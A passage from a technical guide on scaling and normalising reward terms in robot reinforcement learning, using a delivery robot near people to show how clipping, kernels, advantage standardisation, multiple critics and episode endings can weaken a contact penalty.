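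Dividing the delivery robot's whole rescaled reward by 1 + 0.2 + 500 would preserve every preference, because it scales every term by the same positive factor. If the designer later added an arrival bonus outside the division, the division would no longer preserve every preference when the weights changed.

A related method divides each score by the highest achievable one. *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to find objects in images, excludes one penalty term from this maximum because the term's best value is 0. In the delivery robot's original reward, the highest return is 16, for a proper trip. Dividing by 16 gives 1 for success, −2.6 for a contact halfway and 0 for standing still. This scale is convenient for presenting the design to people who have to approve it.

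### Clipping and tanh squashing

Clipping and tanh are nonlinear, so adjusting the weights can't undo them. Tanh preserves the order of individual values, but a return is a sum, so applying tanh to each value before adding them can reverse the order of two returns.

Contact force illustrates this. Suppose the delivery robot's contact term is tanh(F/50), where F is the force in newtons:

- A light touch of 10 N scores 0.197.
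- A knock of 150 N scores 0.995.
- A blow of 600 N scores 1.000.

With a contact weight of 500, the penalty for the 600 N blow is only 2.5 points larger than the penalty for the 150 N knock. The robot earns 0.8 points per step at full speed, so it would accept the much harder impact to save about a third of a second. Two knocks would incur almost twice the penalty of one blow, and six light touches would also incur a larger penalty than the blow. A designer who chose 50 N because most contacts in simulation were gentle would have removed nearly all the information about the dangerous ones from the penalty.

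Changing the scale to 600 N gives 0.24 for the knock and 0.76 for the blow, a difference of about 260 points after weighting. Simply dividing the force by 600 gives 0.25 and 1, and the penalty keeps increasing for harder impacts. This linear scaling is usually better for harm, unless injury data support a different curve.

Squashing is more useful when a reward value comes from a source that can be badly wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) adds a learned correction to an existing reward and uses tanh to keep the correction between −1 and 1. The bounded correction can't outweigh an existing reward that varies over a much larger range, so the method scales down existing rewards with a large spread. Similarly, a contact term capped at 1 can't outweigh 160 points of progress reward.

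Clipping similarly stops a single faulty reading of 10,000 N from dominating a training batch. It is risky when it applies to the total reward instead of a sensor value. If a designer clips the delivery robot's original reward to between −1 and 1 at each step, the contact penalty of 50 becomes about 1. A trip with a contact halfway then has a return of about 7, well above the return for standing still. A penalty of 1.6 million would shrink to the same size, and nobody could tell this from the weights written in the reward function.

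### Gaussian kernels and their flat regions

The exponential terms that reward walking robots for following a command are usually Gaussian kernels, exp(−e²/σ²), where e is the error and σ sets the error tolerance. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020) used a Gaussian kernel for every term based on a continuous physical quantity and designed the contact terms separately.

Kernels became popular partly because they remove a reason to end an episode early. Consider a delivery robot early in training that loses 1 point per step because its speed is wrong by 1 metre per second. Over 200 steps it loses 200 points, so touching someone immediately, for a penalty of 50, is the better deal. The developers of *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) encountered this problem with a plain distance penalty, which made falling the more rewarding strategy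 at the start of training. They replaced it with a logistic kernel, another bell-shaped curve. *Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the formula as a cost:

K(e) = −1 / (exp(αe) + 2 + exp(−αe))

The cost is −0.25 for a perfect match and rises towards 0 as the error grows, so this term never makes continuing the episode worse than ending it. The parameter α sets how sensitive the cost is to errors. The earlier rule about constants explains why this works. For small errors, a Gaussian kernel is roughly 1 − e²/σ², which is a squared-error penalty plus a bonus of 1 for every step.

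The price is that the kernel is nearly flat for large errors. The table below shows the scores for a narrow kernel, a wide one and a version without the square:

| Error | exp(−e²/σ²), σ = 0.5 | exp(−e²/σ²), σ = 1.5 | exp(−e/σ), σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.37 |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

With the narrow kernel and a command to drive at 1 metre per second, standing still scores 0.02 and rolling backwards at half a metre per second scores 0.0001, so the robot gains almost nothing by stopping its backward roll. The last column matters to anyone who copies parameters from a paper. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (Heyrman, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls its kernel Gaussian, but the formula has no square, so the same σ gives a sharper peak and a longer tail than a Gaussian.

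In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) calculated the range of errors over which the kernel is useful for learning. Its slope is steepest at an error of about 0.7σ, then falls to 30% of that peak at 1.6σ and 3.5% at 2.2σ. Chen's method follows the slope directly through a learned model of the robot. PPO instead compares the returns of actions it has tried, but it has the same difficulty where the kernel is flat because those actions all earn similar rewards. Chen's humanoid avoids the flat region by starting from the reference movement and learning only corrections to it. Without this, it needed an average of 23% more training iterations over three runs to reach the target score.

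*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports a more visible failure on difficult terrain. When the only reward for following the commanded speed was an exponential kernel, the robot moved cautiously and never crossed the terrain. The paper addressed this by adding a bonus for keeping forward speed within a band around the commanded speed.

The kernel is also flat at the top, which matters more near people. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid with σ = 0.5 and found that it crept forward whenever the command was to stand still. At a drift of 0.2 metres per second, the kernel still gives 85% of its maximum reward. For small drifts, the lost reward shrinks with the square of the speed, while any benefit, such as easier balance, may shrink only in proportion to the speed. If so, some drift always increases the total reward. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, active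 only when the command was zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second. A delivery robot waiting for someone to pass would need the same penalty, because moving towards a person is a fault even at low speed.

Designers have several ways to keep large errors from looking alike:

- *Learning multiple gaits of quadruped robot using hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) adds a wide and a narrow logistic kernel for linear velocity. At an error of 1, the narrow kernel has lost almost all its value while the wide one keeps 79% of its peak.
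- *Make Tracking Easy* (2026) starts with a large σ and reduces it steadily, so that the robot learns the rough movement first. If σ fell from 1 to 0.25, for example, the score for an error of 0.5 would drop from 0.78 to 0.02. The version to check for safety is the final one.
- *HuMBLE* (2026) combines an exponential kernel with a quadratic penalty and adapts the error scale to each movement. Large errors keep getting more expensive, but the cost no longer has a floor, so the designer has to check again whether ending an episode early pays.

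Choosing σ also changes a term's effective weight. A small error e lowers the reward from a kernel of weight w by about we²/σ², so halving σ quadruples the penalty. *UniLab* (2026) uses σ = 0.3 for the position of a humanoid's root, 0.4 for its orientation, 1.0 for the linear velocity of its body parts and 3.14 for their angular velocity. An error equal to σ reduces each kernel to 0.37 of its maximum. The σ values therefore reflect which errors the designers consider equally bad, and they deserve as much scrutiny as the weights.

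A kernel is a poor choice for a quantity whose largest values are the most dangerous. If the robot exceeds a speed limit near people, a narrow kernel gives it almost no extra reward for slowing down from 1.5 to 1 metre per second over the limit.

### A procedure for choosing the ranges

The ranges used to scale the reward terms should come from physical or injury limits, not from the values seen in the first training runs, because you can learn little about what a person can tolerate from the forces an untrained robot typically produces.

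1. Write down each raw measurement with its unit, and note whether it accumulates over time or happens as an event. Progress accumulates, while a contact is an event.
2. Take the range of each machine quantity from the hardware. Motors have a maximum torque and wheels a top speed. Sabatini and colleagues base their joint penalty on soft limits, so it is zero within them and grows with the distance beyond them.
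3. Take the range of each harm from injury data for the people and body parts at risk. It should extend to the hardest impact the robot could cause, including with a full load.
4. Use plain division wherever differences matter. If a term needs a cap or a squash, place the flat part beyond the worst credible value and record how often readings reach it.
5. Choose the weights, then convert them back to the original units. For plain division, the implied weight is w/m, and for small errors under a Gaussian kernel it is w/σ².
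6. Add up each term over a whole trip, and recalculate the returns and the indifference point with the scaled reward, including any constant the scaling has added.

For the delivery robot with C = 50, the record would look like this:

| Term | Unit | Range and its source | Scaled weight | Implied weight on the raw term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | metres per step | 0.1, from top speed and step length | 1 | 10 | +200 per completed trip |
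| Moving | 1 or 0 per step | 1, by definition | −0.2 | −0.2 | −40 per completed trip |
| Contact | 1 or 0 per event | 1, by definition | −500 | −500 | −500 per contact |

Dividing the implied weights by 10 recovers the original 1, −0.02 and −50.

The designer has to repeat the calculation whenever a unit, a sensor or the control rate changes. Suppose an engineer raises the control rate from 10 to 50 steps per second and divides progress by its new maximum of 0.02 metres per step. Every scaled term still has a maximum of 1 and the weights are unchanged, but a trip now has 1,000 steps, so success returns 800 and a contact halfway returns −100. The indifference point rises from 28% to 89%. Multiplying the terms that accumulate by the duration of a time step prevents this, provided that the penalty for a contact stays a fixed amount per event. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged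 robots* uses this scaling for many of its costs.

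## Choose the normalisation inside the learning algorithm

Even if the designer has put the reward terms on a common scale, the learning algorithm usually rescales them, because neural networks learn poorly from very large numbers. The delivery robot's returns run from 16 for a completed trip to about −1.6 million for a contact, if C has the value that the safety goal requires. Some algorithms divide the whole reward by one number, which preserves the designer's intended ratio between the penalty for a contact and the reward for a metre of progress. Others rescale each term separately, so that ratio depends on the training data. The method is often a library default, and the written reward function doesn't show which one is in use.

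### Scaling by running statistics of the return

A common method is to divide every reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation (SD) of the return. This leaves the indifference point and the ratios between the weights unchanged.

Some versions also subtract a running mean. *K-Score* (Xia and Li, 2025) gives the usual formula as (G − μ) / (σ + ε), where G is the return, μ and σ are its running mean and standard deviation, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Subtracting a mean from the return is mostly harmless because it shifts the score of every action equally, but doing so to the reward at each step is riskier because shifting every step's reward by a constant can favour ending episodes early.

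Running statistics also lag behind the robot's current returns. Xia and Li point out that an average over all past returns still includes the old ones, although returns change as the policy improves. Suppose the delivery robot touches someone on one trip in 10 during the first half of training and on one in 1,000 during the second. The SD over the whole history is about 350,000, seven times the 50,600 of the second half alone, so the scaled rewards are a seventh of the size they should be. PPO usually standardises the advantages again before it updates the policy, so the lag mainly affects the critic, the network that predicts the value of each state.

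The larger danger is that some libraries clip the scaled reward, often to between −10 and 10. With a divisor of 50,600, the contact penalty scales to −31.6 and the clip cuts it to −10, which has the same effect as lowering C to about 506,000. If contacts then fall to one in 100,000 trips, the divisor drops to about 5,060 and the clip effectively lowers C to about 50,600. That penalty corresponds to a tolerated rate of one contact in about 3,200 trips instead of one in 100,000, so the clip loosens the safety goal as the robot gets safer. The exact figures depend on how a library measures the return. A designer who needs a large penalty should turn the clip off or move it beyond the scaled penalty.

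### Rescaling what the critic learns

Large penalties make the critic especially hard to train because it has to predict their actual size. PPO trains the critic on squared errors, so an error of 1.6 million becomes about 2.6 trillion.

PopArt, a method for rescaling value targets, lets the critic learn a standardised value n(s) instead and converts it back with V(s) = σ n(s) + μ. Here μ and σ track the mean and SD of the values the critic should predict. Each time they change, to μ′ and σ′, all predictions would shift at once. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the weights w and the bias b of the network's last layer:

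w′ = σw / σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

Every V(s) is then exactly the same as before the change. Return-based scaling, a related method, divides the critic's prediction errors by one estimate of their typical size, which it computes from the spread of the rewards and the size of the returns.

Both methods work on the total reward, so neither changes the designer's weights or stops one term from drowning out another. With σ at 50,600, the 16-point difference between completing a trip and standing still shrinks to 0.0003 in the critic's output, which is probably smaller than ordinary prediction errors. The critic may therefore learn where contacts happen but almost nothing about which route is quicker.

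### Standardising the advantages of each batch

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* names three PPO libraries (Stable Baselines3, RSL-RL and skrl) that standardise the advantages within each batch by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the batch SD. All reward terms share the divisor, so the weights keep their ratios here too. But a rare, very large penalty can dominate the divisor.

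To see how, treat each trip as a single action whose advantage is its return minus the average return. (Real advantages differ from step to step and depend on the critic, but the problem of scale is the same.) Suppose that returns from progress and energy vary between trips with an SD of 2 points, and that one trip in 1,000 ends in contact. The contact penalty then adds its own spread of C√(p(1 − p)), where p is the contact rate:

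| | C = 50 | C = 1.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| SD of the total return | 2.5 | 50,600 |
| Standardised size of a contact | −19.6 | −31.6 |
| Standardised size of 1 point of progress | 0.39 | 0.00002 |
| Standardised size of a 16-point trip | 6.3 | 0.0003 |

Multiplying C by 32,000 makes the push against contact only 1.6 times as strong. Nearly all of the increase goes into weakening the other signals, which is one reason very large penalties cause numerical trouble.

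The effect also varies from batch to batch. With p = 0.001, a batch of 1,000 trips has a 0.999^1000 ≈ 37% chance of containing no contact. The SD of such a batch is 2, so a point of progress has a standardised size of 0.5, about 25,000 times its size in a batch with one contact. Some batches therefore train the policy almost entirely on contact, and others only on speed and energy. PPO limits how far any one batch can move the policy, but over several batches without a contact the policy could still drift towards passing people faster and closer.

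Raising C in stages keeps more of the signal. With C = 100 and one contact in 10 trips, a 16-point trip has a standardised size of 0.53. This falls to 0.05 with C = 10,000 and one contact in 1,000 trips, and to 0.003 with the final C of 1.6 million and one contact in 100,000 trips. The final size is still ten times what it would be if training had started at the full penalty and reached one contact in 1,000 trips.

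### Giving each group of terms its own critic

Another way to stop one reward term from dominating the others is to train several critics. Each critic predicts the return from one term or group of terms. The algorithm standardises each set of advantages separately and trains the policy on their sum.

Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, used three critics to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk while moving an arm on its back. One critic covered walking, one the arm and one the timing of the robot's footsteps. In simulation, while the robot stood and moved its hand along a semicircle, the average position error was 1.8 cm, compared with 3.9 cm for an earlier controller that couldn't walk while moving the arm. The policy also worked on the real robot.

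The same researchers tested how much the weights mattered by multiplying all the walking rewards, or all the arm rewards, by 5 or 10. With a single critic, the robot learned only the task with the larger rewards. With three critics, the scaling made hardly any difference. They present this as an advantage because it reduces tuning, and it is one for walking and reaching. But a designer who multiplies the penalty for an injury by 10 may also find that the robot behaves the same as before.

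#### Why the contact penalty cancels out

Let x be 1 if a trip ends in contact, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The contact term −Cx has a mean of −Cp and an SD of C√(p(1 − p)). Standardised on its own, a contact has the value

(−C + Cp) / (C√(p(1 − p))) = −√((1 − p) / p)

The penalty C cancels out, so the result depends only on how often contacts happen. It is the same for a penalty of 50 as for one of 1.6 million.

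If the algorithm adds the standardised contact and driving terms with equal weight, it in effect sets its own C. Driving returns have an SD of 2 points, so dividing them by 2 and contacts by √(p(1 − p)) is the same as charging 2/√(p(1 − p)) points per contact:

| Contact rate p | Standardised size of a contact | Batches of 1,000 trips without a contact | Effective C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | almost none | 6.7 |
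| 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 0.004% | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31.6 | 37% | 63 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 316 | 99% | 632 |

With an effective C of 63, the delivery robot's indifference point is about 22%. The designer set a limit of one contact in 100,000 trips, but the algorithm is optimising a reward under which about one in five is acceptable. Each contact also counts least early in training, when the robot is most dangerous.

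In a batch without contacts, the contact term is zero on every trip and gives no signal. A learned critic's predictions of contact will still vary a little from state to state, however, and dividing them by their small SD scales that variation up to an SD of 1. This helps if the critic has learned which situations are risky, but otherwise the policy learns from noise.

#### Putting the weights back

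Designers can apply weights after standardisation. Sood, Nakhwa and colleagues (2025), in *APEX*, trained a four-legged Go2 robot with one critic for imitating an animal's gait and another for following commands and avoiding waste. They standardised each group's advantages, then multiplied each by 0.5. Training remained stable when they scaled rewards by up to 30 times, and on the real robot the trotting policy climbed 10 cm stairs in all five attempts. In a design like this, the two 0.5 weights set the balance between the groups, so the weights in the reward table only set the balance within each group.

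For a rare harm, even these later weights don't give a fixed exchange rate. To restore a C of 1.6 million, the contact group would need about 25,000 times the weight of the driving group if contacts happen on one trip in 1,000, but only about 2,500 times if they happen on one in 100,000. The designer would have to keep changing the weight as the robot improved, based on a contact rate that is hard to measure.

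Putting contact and progress in the same group is simpler, because standardising a group as a whole preserves the ratios within it, such as the ratio between the termination penalty of 400 and the weight of 2 for following the commanded speed in ANYmal's walking group. The group's shared divisor then causes the same problem as in ordinary PPO, but C keeps its meaning.

The scaling test is useful on any robot. If a designer multiplies the contact weight by 10, retrains and sees no change in behaviour, something inside the algorithm has probably removed the weight or reached a limit beyond which a larger weight has no further effect.

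### Keeping the ratios but ranking the terms

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* proposes GCR-PPO, which has a separate critic output for each reward term. GCR-PPO subtracts the mean from each term's advantage, then divides all the advantages by the standard deviation of their sum. This gives the combined advantage a standard deviation of 1 and keeps the terms in proportion, so the normalisation doesn't erase the reward weights.

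It then does something that ordinary PPO doesn't. It calculates a gradient for each term, which is the direction in which that term would change the policy. Two gradients g and h conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. In that case, the algorithm removes from the lower-ranking gradient g the part that opposes h:

g ← g − (g·h / |h|²) h

Task terms, such as following a commanded speed, rank above regularisers, which keep the movement stable or efficient. If two terms have the same rank, each loses the part that opposes the other.

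The ranking becomes a serious matter when a regulariser protects people. The paper counts torque penalties and joint-limit costs as regularisers, and a designer might well file a contact penalty with them, since walking rewards usually list collisions among the penalties. Suppose a policy update can change the delivery robot's speed and its distance from people. Progress pushes for (1, 0), which means driving faster. The contact term pushes for (−3, 1), which means slowing down a lot and keeping further away. The combined update depends on the ranking:

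| Rank of the contact term | Change in speed | Change in distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking, as in PPO | −2 | +1 |
| Regulariser, below progress | +1 | +1 |
| Task term, equal to progress | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Above progress | −2.9 | +1.3 |

As a regulariser, the contact term can't slow the robot down. If its weight were multiplied by a million, the robot would keep much further away from people but still speed up, because the algorithm removes everything that opposes progress. Listing contact as a task term doesn't solve this either, and only ranking it above progress does. Such rankings have a long history in robotics, where older controllers fitted less important goals around critical ones such as balance and obstacle avoidance.

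The published experiments compare the total reward of GCR-PPO and PPO on 13 tasks in Isaac Lab, a robot simulator. They don't test a ranking that puts safety first. GCR-PPO scored higher on 10 tasks, although three of those gains were below 0.3%. The gain was statistically significant on four tasks, but GCR-PPO did significantly worse on a task where a Go2 robot walks on rough ground. On average, GCR-PPO raised the reward by 4.6%, measured against the midpoint of the two scores. Without the ranking the gain was 4.8%, so on these tasks the benefit came from resolving conflicts and not from putting task terms first. The ranking mattered on two tasks with extra style goals. With the ranking, GCR-PPO averaged 41% above PPO on those tasks, and without it, 17% below.

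A higher total reward doesn't show that a robot is safer. The total could rise because the robot moves faster, even while one of its penalties gets worse. The experiments also don't measure harm to people.

### Standardising each reward before weighting it

A similar debate has taken place in language-model training. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) criticises the popular algorithm GRPO, which has a model write several answers to the same question, adds up each answer's rewards and standardises the totals within that group. With two yes-or-no rewards and two answers, the totals might be 0 and 1, or 0 and 2. Both pairs become −0.71 and 0.71, although the better answer met only one goal in the first pair and both goals in the second.

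Their alternative, GDPO, standardises each reward within the group, multiplies it by its weight and adds the results. It then standardises the sums over the whole batch. The 0 and 2 become −1.41 and 1.41 before that last step, so the stronger answer counts for more.

A small language model trained with GDPO to use software tools reached 32.8% average accuracy and got the format right 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. Leaving out the division by the SD would have kept the original proportions, but the model trained that way got the format right 0% of the time.

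All of these results are for language models. Liu and colleagues did not test GDPO on robots or with rare, severe harms, and their main argument applies poorly to PPO. GRPO loses the distinction between totals of 1 and 2 because it gives each small group its own divisor. PPO uses one divisor for the whole batch, so within the batch an advantage of 2 still counts twice as much as an advantage of 1. GDPO also cancels C, just as separate critics do.

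They trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its answers under 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The length limit was much easier to learn. Cutting its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on a competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. A weight may therefore do little if one goal is much easier than the other, and this deserves more attention from robot designers.

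Giving the model the length reward only if its answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on the competition test rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. With this condition in place, lowering the weight on length had a steadier effect.

For the delivery robot, copying this recipe literally would be dangerous. Avoiding contact is easier than delivering the parcel, because a robot can do it by standing still. If the contact penalty applied only to successful deliveries, touching someone on a failed trip would not be penalised. The robot should instead get its progress reward only if the trip is free of contact. A trip with contact halfway then returns −2 − C instead of 8 − C, and standing still scores higher for any positive C.

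This corrects the ranking of the outcomes but hardly changes how much risk the robot tolerates. The indifference point becomes 16 / (18 + C), so at C = 50 it falls from 28% to 24%. The robot also gets its progress reward only at the end of the trip, which slows learning. A condition it can check at every step, such as rewarding progress near people only below a speed limit, avoids this delay.

### Robust statistics and Kalman filters

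Some methods treat extreme values as outliers. In *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2022) show both a benefit and a drawback of this. A simulated five-link arm had to reach into a hole 20 cm wide without hitting the ground. Instead of PPO, they used an algorithm that tried out sets of 15 movement parameters, fitted a simple curved surface to the returns and moved towards better values.

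They compared ordinary standardisation with a robust version. The robust version standardises the returns, sets aside values more than 3 standard deviations from the mean and repeats this on the rest until few extreme values remain. It then replaces each outlier with the lowest or highest of the remaining values.

When touching the ground carried a large penalty, only the robust version learned to reach into the hole. Under ordinary standardisation, the penalty presumably squeezed the differences between other attempts into too small a range, as happens with the delivery robot's 16 points. In a variant of the task, the depth of the hole varied randomly and touching the ground scaled down the reward. The robust version learned faster but hit the ground slightly more often, because it had softened the punishment.

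Robust standardisation would drastically shrink the delivery robot's penalty for contact. In a batch of 1,000 trips with one contact, it would treat that trip's reward as an outlier and replace it with the reward of the worst ordinary trip, which might be 6 points below average. A penalty of 1.6 million would then count as about 6, and no change to C could raise it. Robust statistics are suitable for faulty sensor readings, but the robot has to learn from a real injury even though it is an outlier.

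Xia and Li propose a Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements. It keeps an estimate m of the average return and a variance P that describes how uncertain this estimate is. The designer chooses Q, the variance with which the true average drifts at each step, and R, the variance of the noise in a single return. For each new return G, the filter calculates

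- P ← P + Q
- K = P / (P + R)
- m ← m + K(G − m)
- P ← (1 − K)P

The normalised return is (G − m) / √(P + ε). If the filter's estimate is uncertain, K is large, so m moves quickly towards the new return.

With PPO, the filter cut the number of episodes needed to reach a target score from 306 to 77 on CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and from 991 to 750 on Lunar Lander. Both tasks are simple simulations. Xia and Li had to search for good values of Q and R for each task and algorithm, and on CartPole the number of episodes ranged from 69 to 170 depending on Q.

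Judging from the formulas, the filter seems to handle rare penalties poorly. P measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread of the returns, and with fixed Q and R it settles at the same value whatever the returns are. With Q = 0.01 and R = 1, which worked best on CartPole, the filter eventually divides every return by about 0.31. This keeps the designer's weights but does not shrink a penalty of 1.6 million. K settles at about 0.095, so one contact lowers m by roughly 150,000, and ordinary trips look far better than average for about the next 90 returns.

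An adaptive version raises R after a surprising return, so a contact would barely move m. But it still divides by √P, so the contact's normalised value would remain enormous. Testing the filter on a task with rare, severe penalties would show whether either version is usable. Xia and Li leave safety-critical uses to future work.

### Choosing a method

For robots working near people, one divisor for the whole reward is the better starting point because it preserves the relative weights that people approved on paper. Standardising terms separately is reasonable for those such as gait style and arm accuracy, where a change in relative weight hurts nobody. If the required penalty is so large that the other terms barely affect training under a shared divisor, switching to separate standardisation only hides the problem. The designer can instead raise the penalty in stages or enforce the limit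 on contacts outside the reward.

With every method, the designer should log the number of contacts and the unscaled total of each term, since normalised rewards aren't comparable between runs. The table lists what else to record.

| Method | Effect on the designer's weights | Effect on a rare penalty | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running SD of the return | Keeps ratios, unless it clips | Inflates the divisor long after contacts become rare; a clip can shrink the penalty | Divisor and share of rewards clipped |
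| PopArt or return-based scaling | Keeps ratios | Leaves the critic little detail about ordinary driving | Critic's error on trips with and without contact |
| Batch standardisation of the total advantage | Keeps ratios within a batch | Limits the push against contact and drowns out other terms in the same batch | Divisor and contacts in each batch |
| Separate critics, standardised by group | Erases ratios between groups, keeps them within a group | Cancels C if contact has its own group; no reliable signal without contacts | SD of each group and the effective C |
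| GCR-PPO | Keeps ratios, then ranks the terms | Removes any push to slow down if contact ranks below progress | Rank of each term and how much of the contact gradient the algorithm removes |
| GDPO | Erases the original scales, then applies new weights | Cancels C | Weights after standardisation and each reward separately |
| Robust standardisation | Keeps ratios for ordinary values only | Treats a contact like the worst ordinary trip | Number and original size of replaced values |
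| Kalman filter with fixed Q and R | Keeps ratios | Leaves the penalty at full size and distorts the average after each contact | m, P and the returns that follow a contact |

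## Set the weights, bonuses, penalties and episode endings

Dividing the whole reward by one number keeps its weights in proportion, but the designer still has to choose them, usually by hand. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated two-legged robot, the MIT Humanoid, to run at a commanded speed. They adjusted the weights of eight reward terms until the robot ran reasonably well. The last two columns of the table below are illustrative and assume ten leg joints and 100 control steps a second.

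| Term | Purpose | Weight | Example | Points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear velocity | Follow the commanded speed | 10 | Error of 0.2 m/s | +9.2 |
| Angular velocity | Follow the commanded turning rate | 5 | Error of 0.2 rad/s | +4.6 |
| Change in action | Keep commands smooth | −0.001 | Every joint target moves 0.05 rad | −0.25 |
| Change in that change | Prevent jitter | −0.0001 | The movement varies by 0.05 rad | −0.025 |
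| Torque | Save energy and limit heat | −0.0001 | 20 N·m at every joint | −0.4 |
| Torque limit | Stay below the motors' maximum | −0.01 | One joint 10 N·m past its soft limit | −0.1 |
| Joint limit | Keep joints off their stops | −10 | One joint 0.05 rad past its soft limit | −0.5 |
| Termination | Discourage falls, extreme speeds and self-collision | −100 | One fall | −100, once |

(The published formula for the joint limit repeats the torque symbols, presumably by mistake. The example uses joint angles.)

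Apart from the termination penalty, the penalty weights differ by a factor of 100,000, but the penalties in the examples differ only by a factor of 20. Most of the spread in the weights comes from units. If Jeon and colleagues had measured torque in kilonewton-metres, its square would be a million times smaller, and the same penalty would need a weight of −100, the same weight as a fall. The penalty on changes in action divides each change by the step length of 0.01 seconds before squaring it. Without that division, the same penalty would need a weight of −10 instead of −0.001. Anyone who copies a weight into another project therefore also has to copy the formula, the units and the control rate.

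The termination penalty is smaller than the reward for seven steps of perfect tracking, or 0.07 seconds of running. A fall reduces the total reward by far more than the penalty because it also ends all later reward. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, perfect tracking gives a discounted total of up to 15 / 0.01 = 1,500 points, so for a robot that already runs well, losing future reward is the main incentive to avoid falling.

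### What ending an episode is worth

Ending an episode also cancels later penalties. If a robot expects to earn r points per step from now on, its expected discounted return is about r / (1 − γ). With a termination penalty of T, the robot therefore gets a higher return by ending the episode on purpose if it expects to lose more than T(1 − γ) per step. An untrained policy can easily reach this threshold, which is 1 point per step for the humanoid and 0.5 points for the delivery robot with C = 50 and γ = 0.99.

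A survival bonus, which is a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends, makes an early ending less attractive. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.5 per step is worth up to 50 points, enough to double what the delivery robot loses by touching someone. A time penalty subtracts a fixed amount at every step, so a time penalty of 0.2 cancels a survival bonus of 0.2.

Some training code replaces any negative total reward with zero. No step can then cost anything, so a robot never gains by ending the episode early. Unfortunately, the clip can also remove the penalties that matter most:

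| Reward function, with C = 50 | Completed trip | Contact halfway | Standing still for 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | −42 | 0 |
| Original, clipped at zero | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| With a time penalty of 0.2 per step | −24 | −62 | −120 |
| With the time penalty, clipped at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the time penalty, clipped before subtracting C | 0 | −50 | 0 |

In the second row, the clip removes the contact penalty, so the robot earns more reward by setting off and hitting someone than by staying still. In the fourth row, every step has a negative total, so the clip makes every reward zero and the robot has nothing to learn from. Subtracting the contact penalty after the clip preserves the penalty, but the robot in the last row still has no reason to deliver anything.

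The time penalty causes trouble even without a clip, because a contact halfway then scores higher than standing still.

### When a person blocks the aisle

Suppose the delivery robot, with C = 50 and a time penalty of 0.2 per step, is halfway along the aisle when a person blocks its way for 30 seconds. Waiting takes 300 steps and loses 60 points. The remaining 100 steps each earn 0.1 for progress and lose 0.02 for energy and 0.2 for time, for a total of −12. Without discounting, waiting and then finishing returns −72, whereas touching the person ends the episode with a return of −50, so the reward function favours contact.

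Abouelazm and colleagues describe the same fault in driving rewards. A human driver would wait behind an obstacle as long as it stayed there, but a trained car may hit the obstacle because the accumulated penalty for waiting exceeds the collision penalty.

Discounting reverses the answer for the delivery robot. With γ = 0.99, 30 seconds of waiting costs 0.2 × (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 19 points, and finishing the trip afterwards adds less than half a point. Even waiting forever would cost only 20. The result is sensitive to settings that many designers would not think of as part of the reward:

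| Control steps per second | γ | Time penalty per step | Cost of waiting and finishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.2 | 72 | Contact |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.2 | 60 | Contact |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 19 | Waiting |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.2 | 98 | Contact |
| 50 | 0.998 | 0.04 | 19 | Waiting |

In the last two rows, an engineer has raised the control rate and adjusted γ so that the robot still looks the same number of seconds ahead. In the fourth row, the engineer forgot to scale the penalties to the shorter time step, so the robot again has a reason to hit the person. The time step, discount factor and rules for ending an episode are all part of the reward design, so a safety review should cover them together.

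The safety goal implies a C of about 1.6 million, at which the robot would have to wait more than nine days before contact gave a higher return. But a designer who raises C in stages will first use much smaller values, at which a shorter wait would be enough. Removing the incentive to make contact altogether is safer, for example by suspending the time penalty while a person is in the way. The designer could also keep the episode running after a contact, with the robot stopped and still incurring the time penalty until the 600-step limit. The return for contact would then be −150 before discounting, well below the −72 for waiting.

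Time limits need care as well. Simulators usually cut off an episode after a fixed number of steps to save computing time, although nothing has happened to the robot. Sabatini and colleagues point out that treating such a timeout as a failure biases the critic, because it wrongly learns that no reward follows. Their correction trains the critic towards

r + γ m V(next state)

Here m is 0 after a real ending and 1 otherwise, including at a timeout. The next state is the one just before the simulator resets the robot. Without the correction, a robot facing 20 points of further waiting penalties would appear to avoid them whenever the episode timed out.

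### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Reward shaping often changes what the robot is paid for. Potential-based shaping, which Jeon and colleagues credit to Ng, Harada and Russell, is designed not to. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says roughly how promising that state is. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

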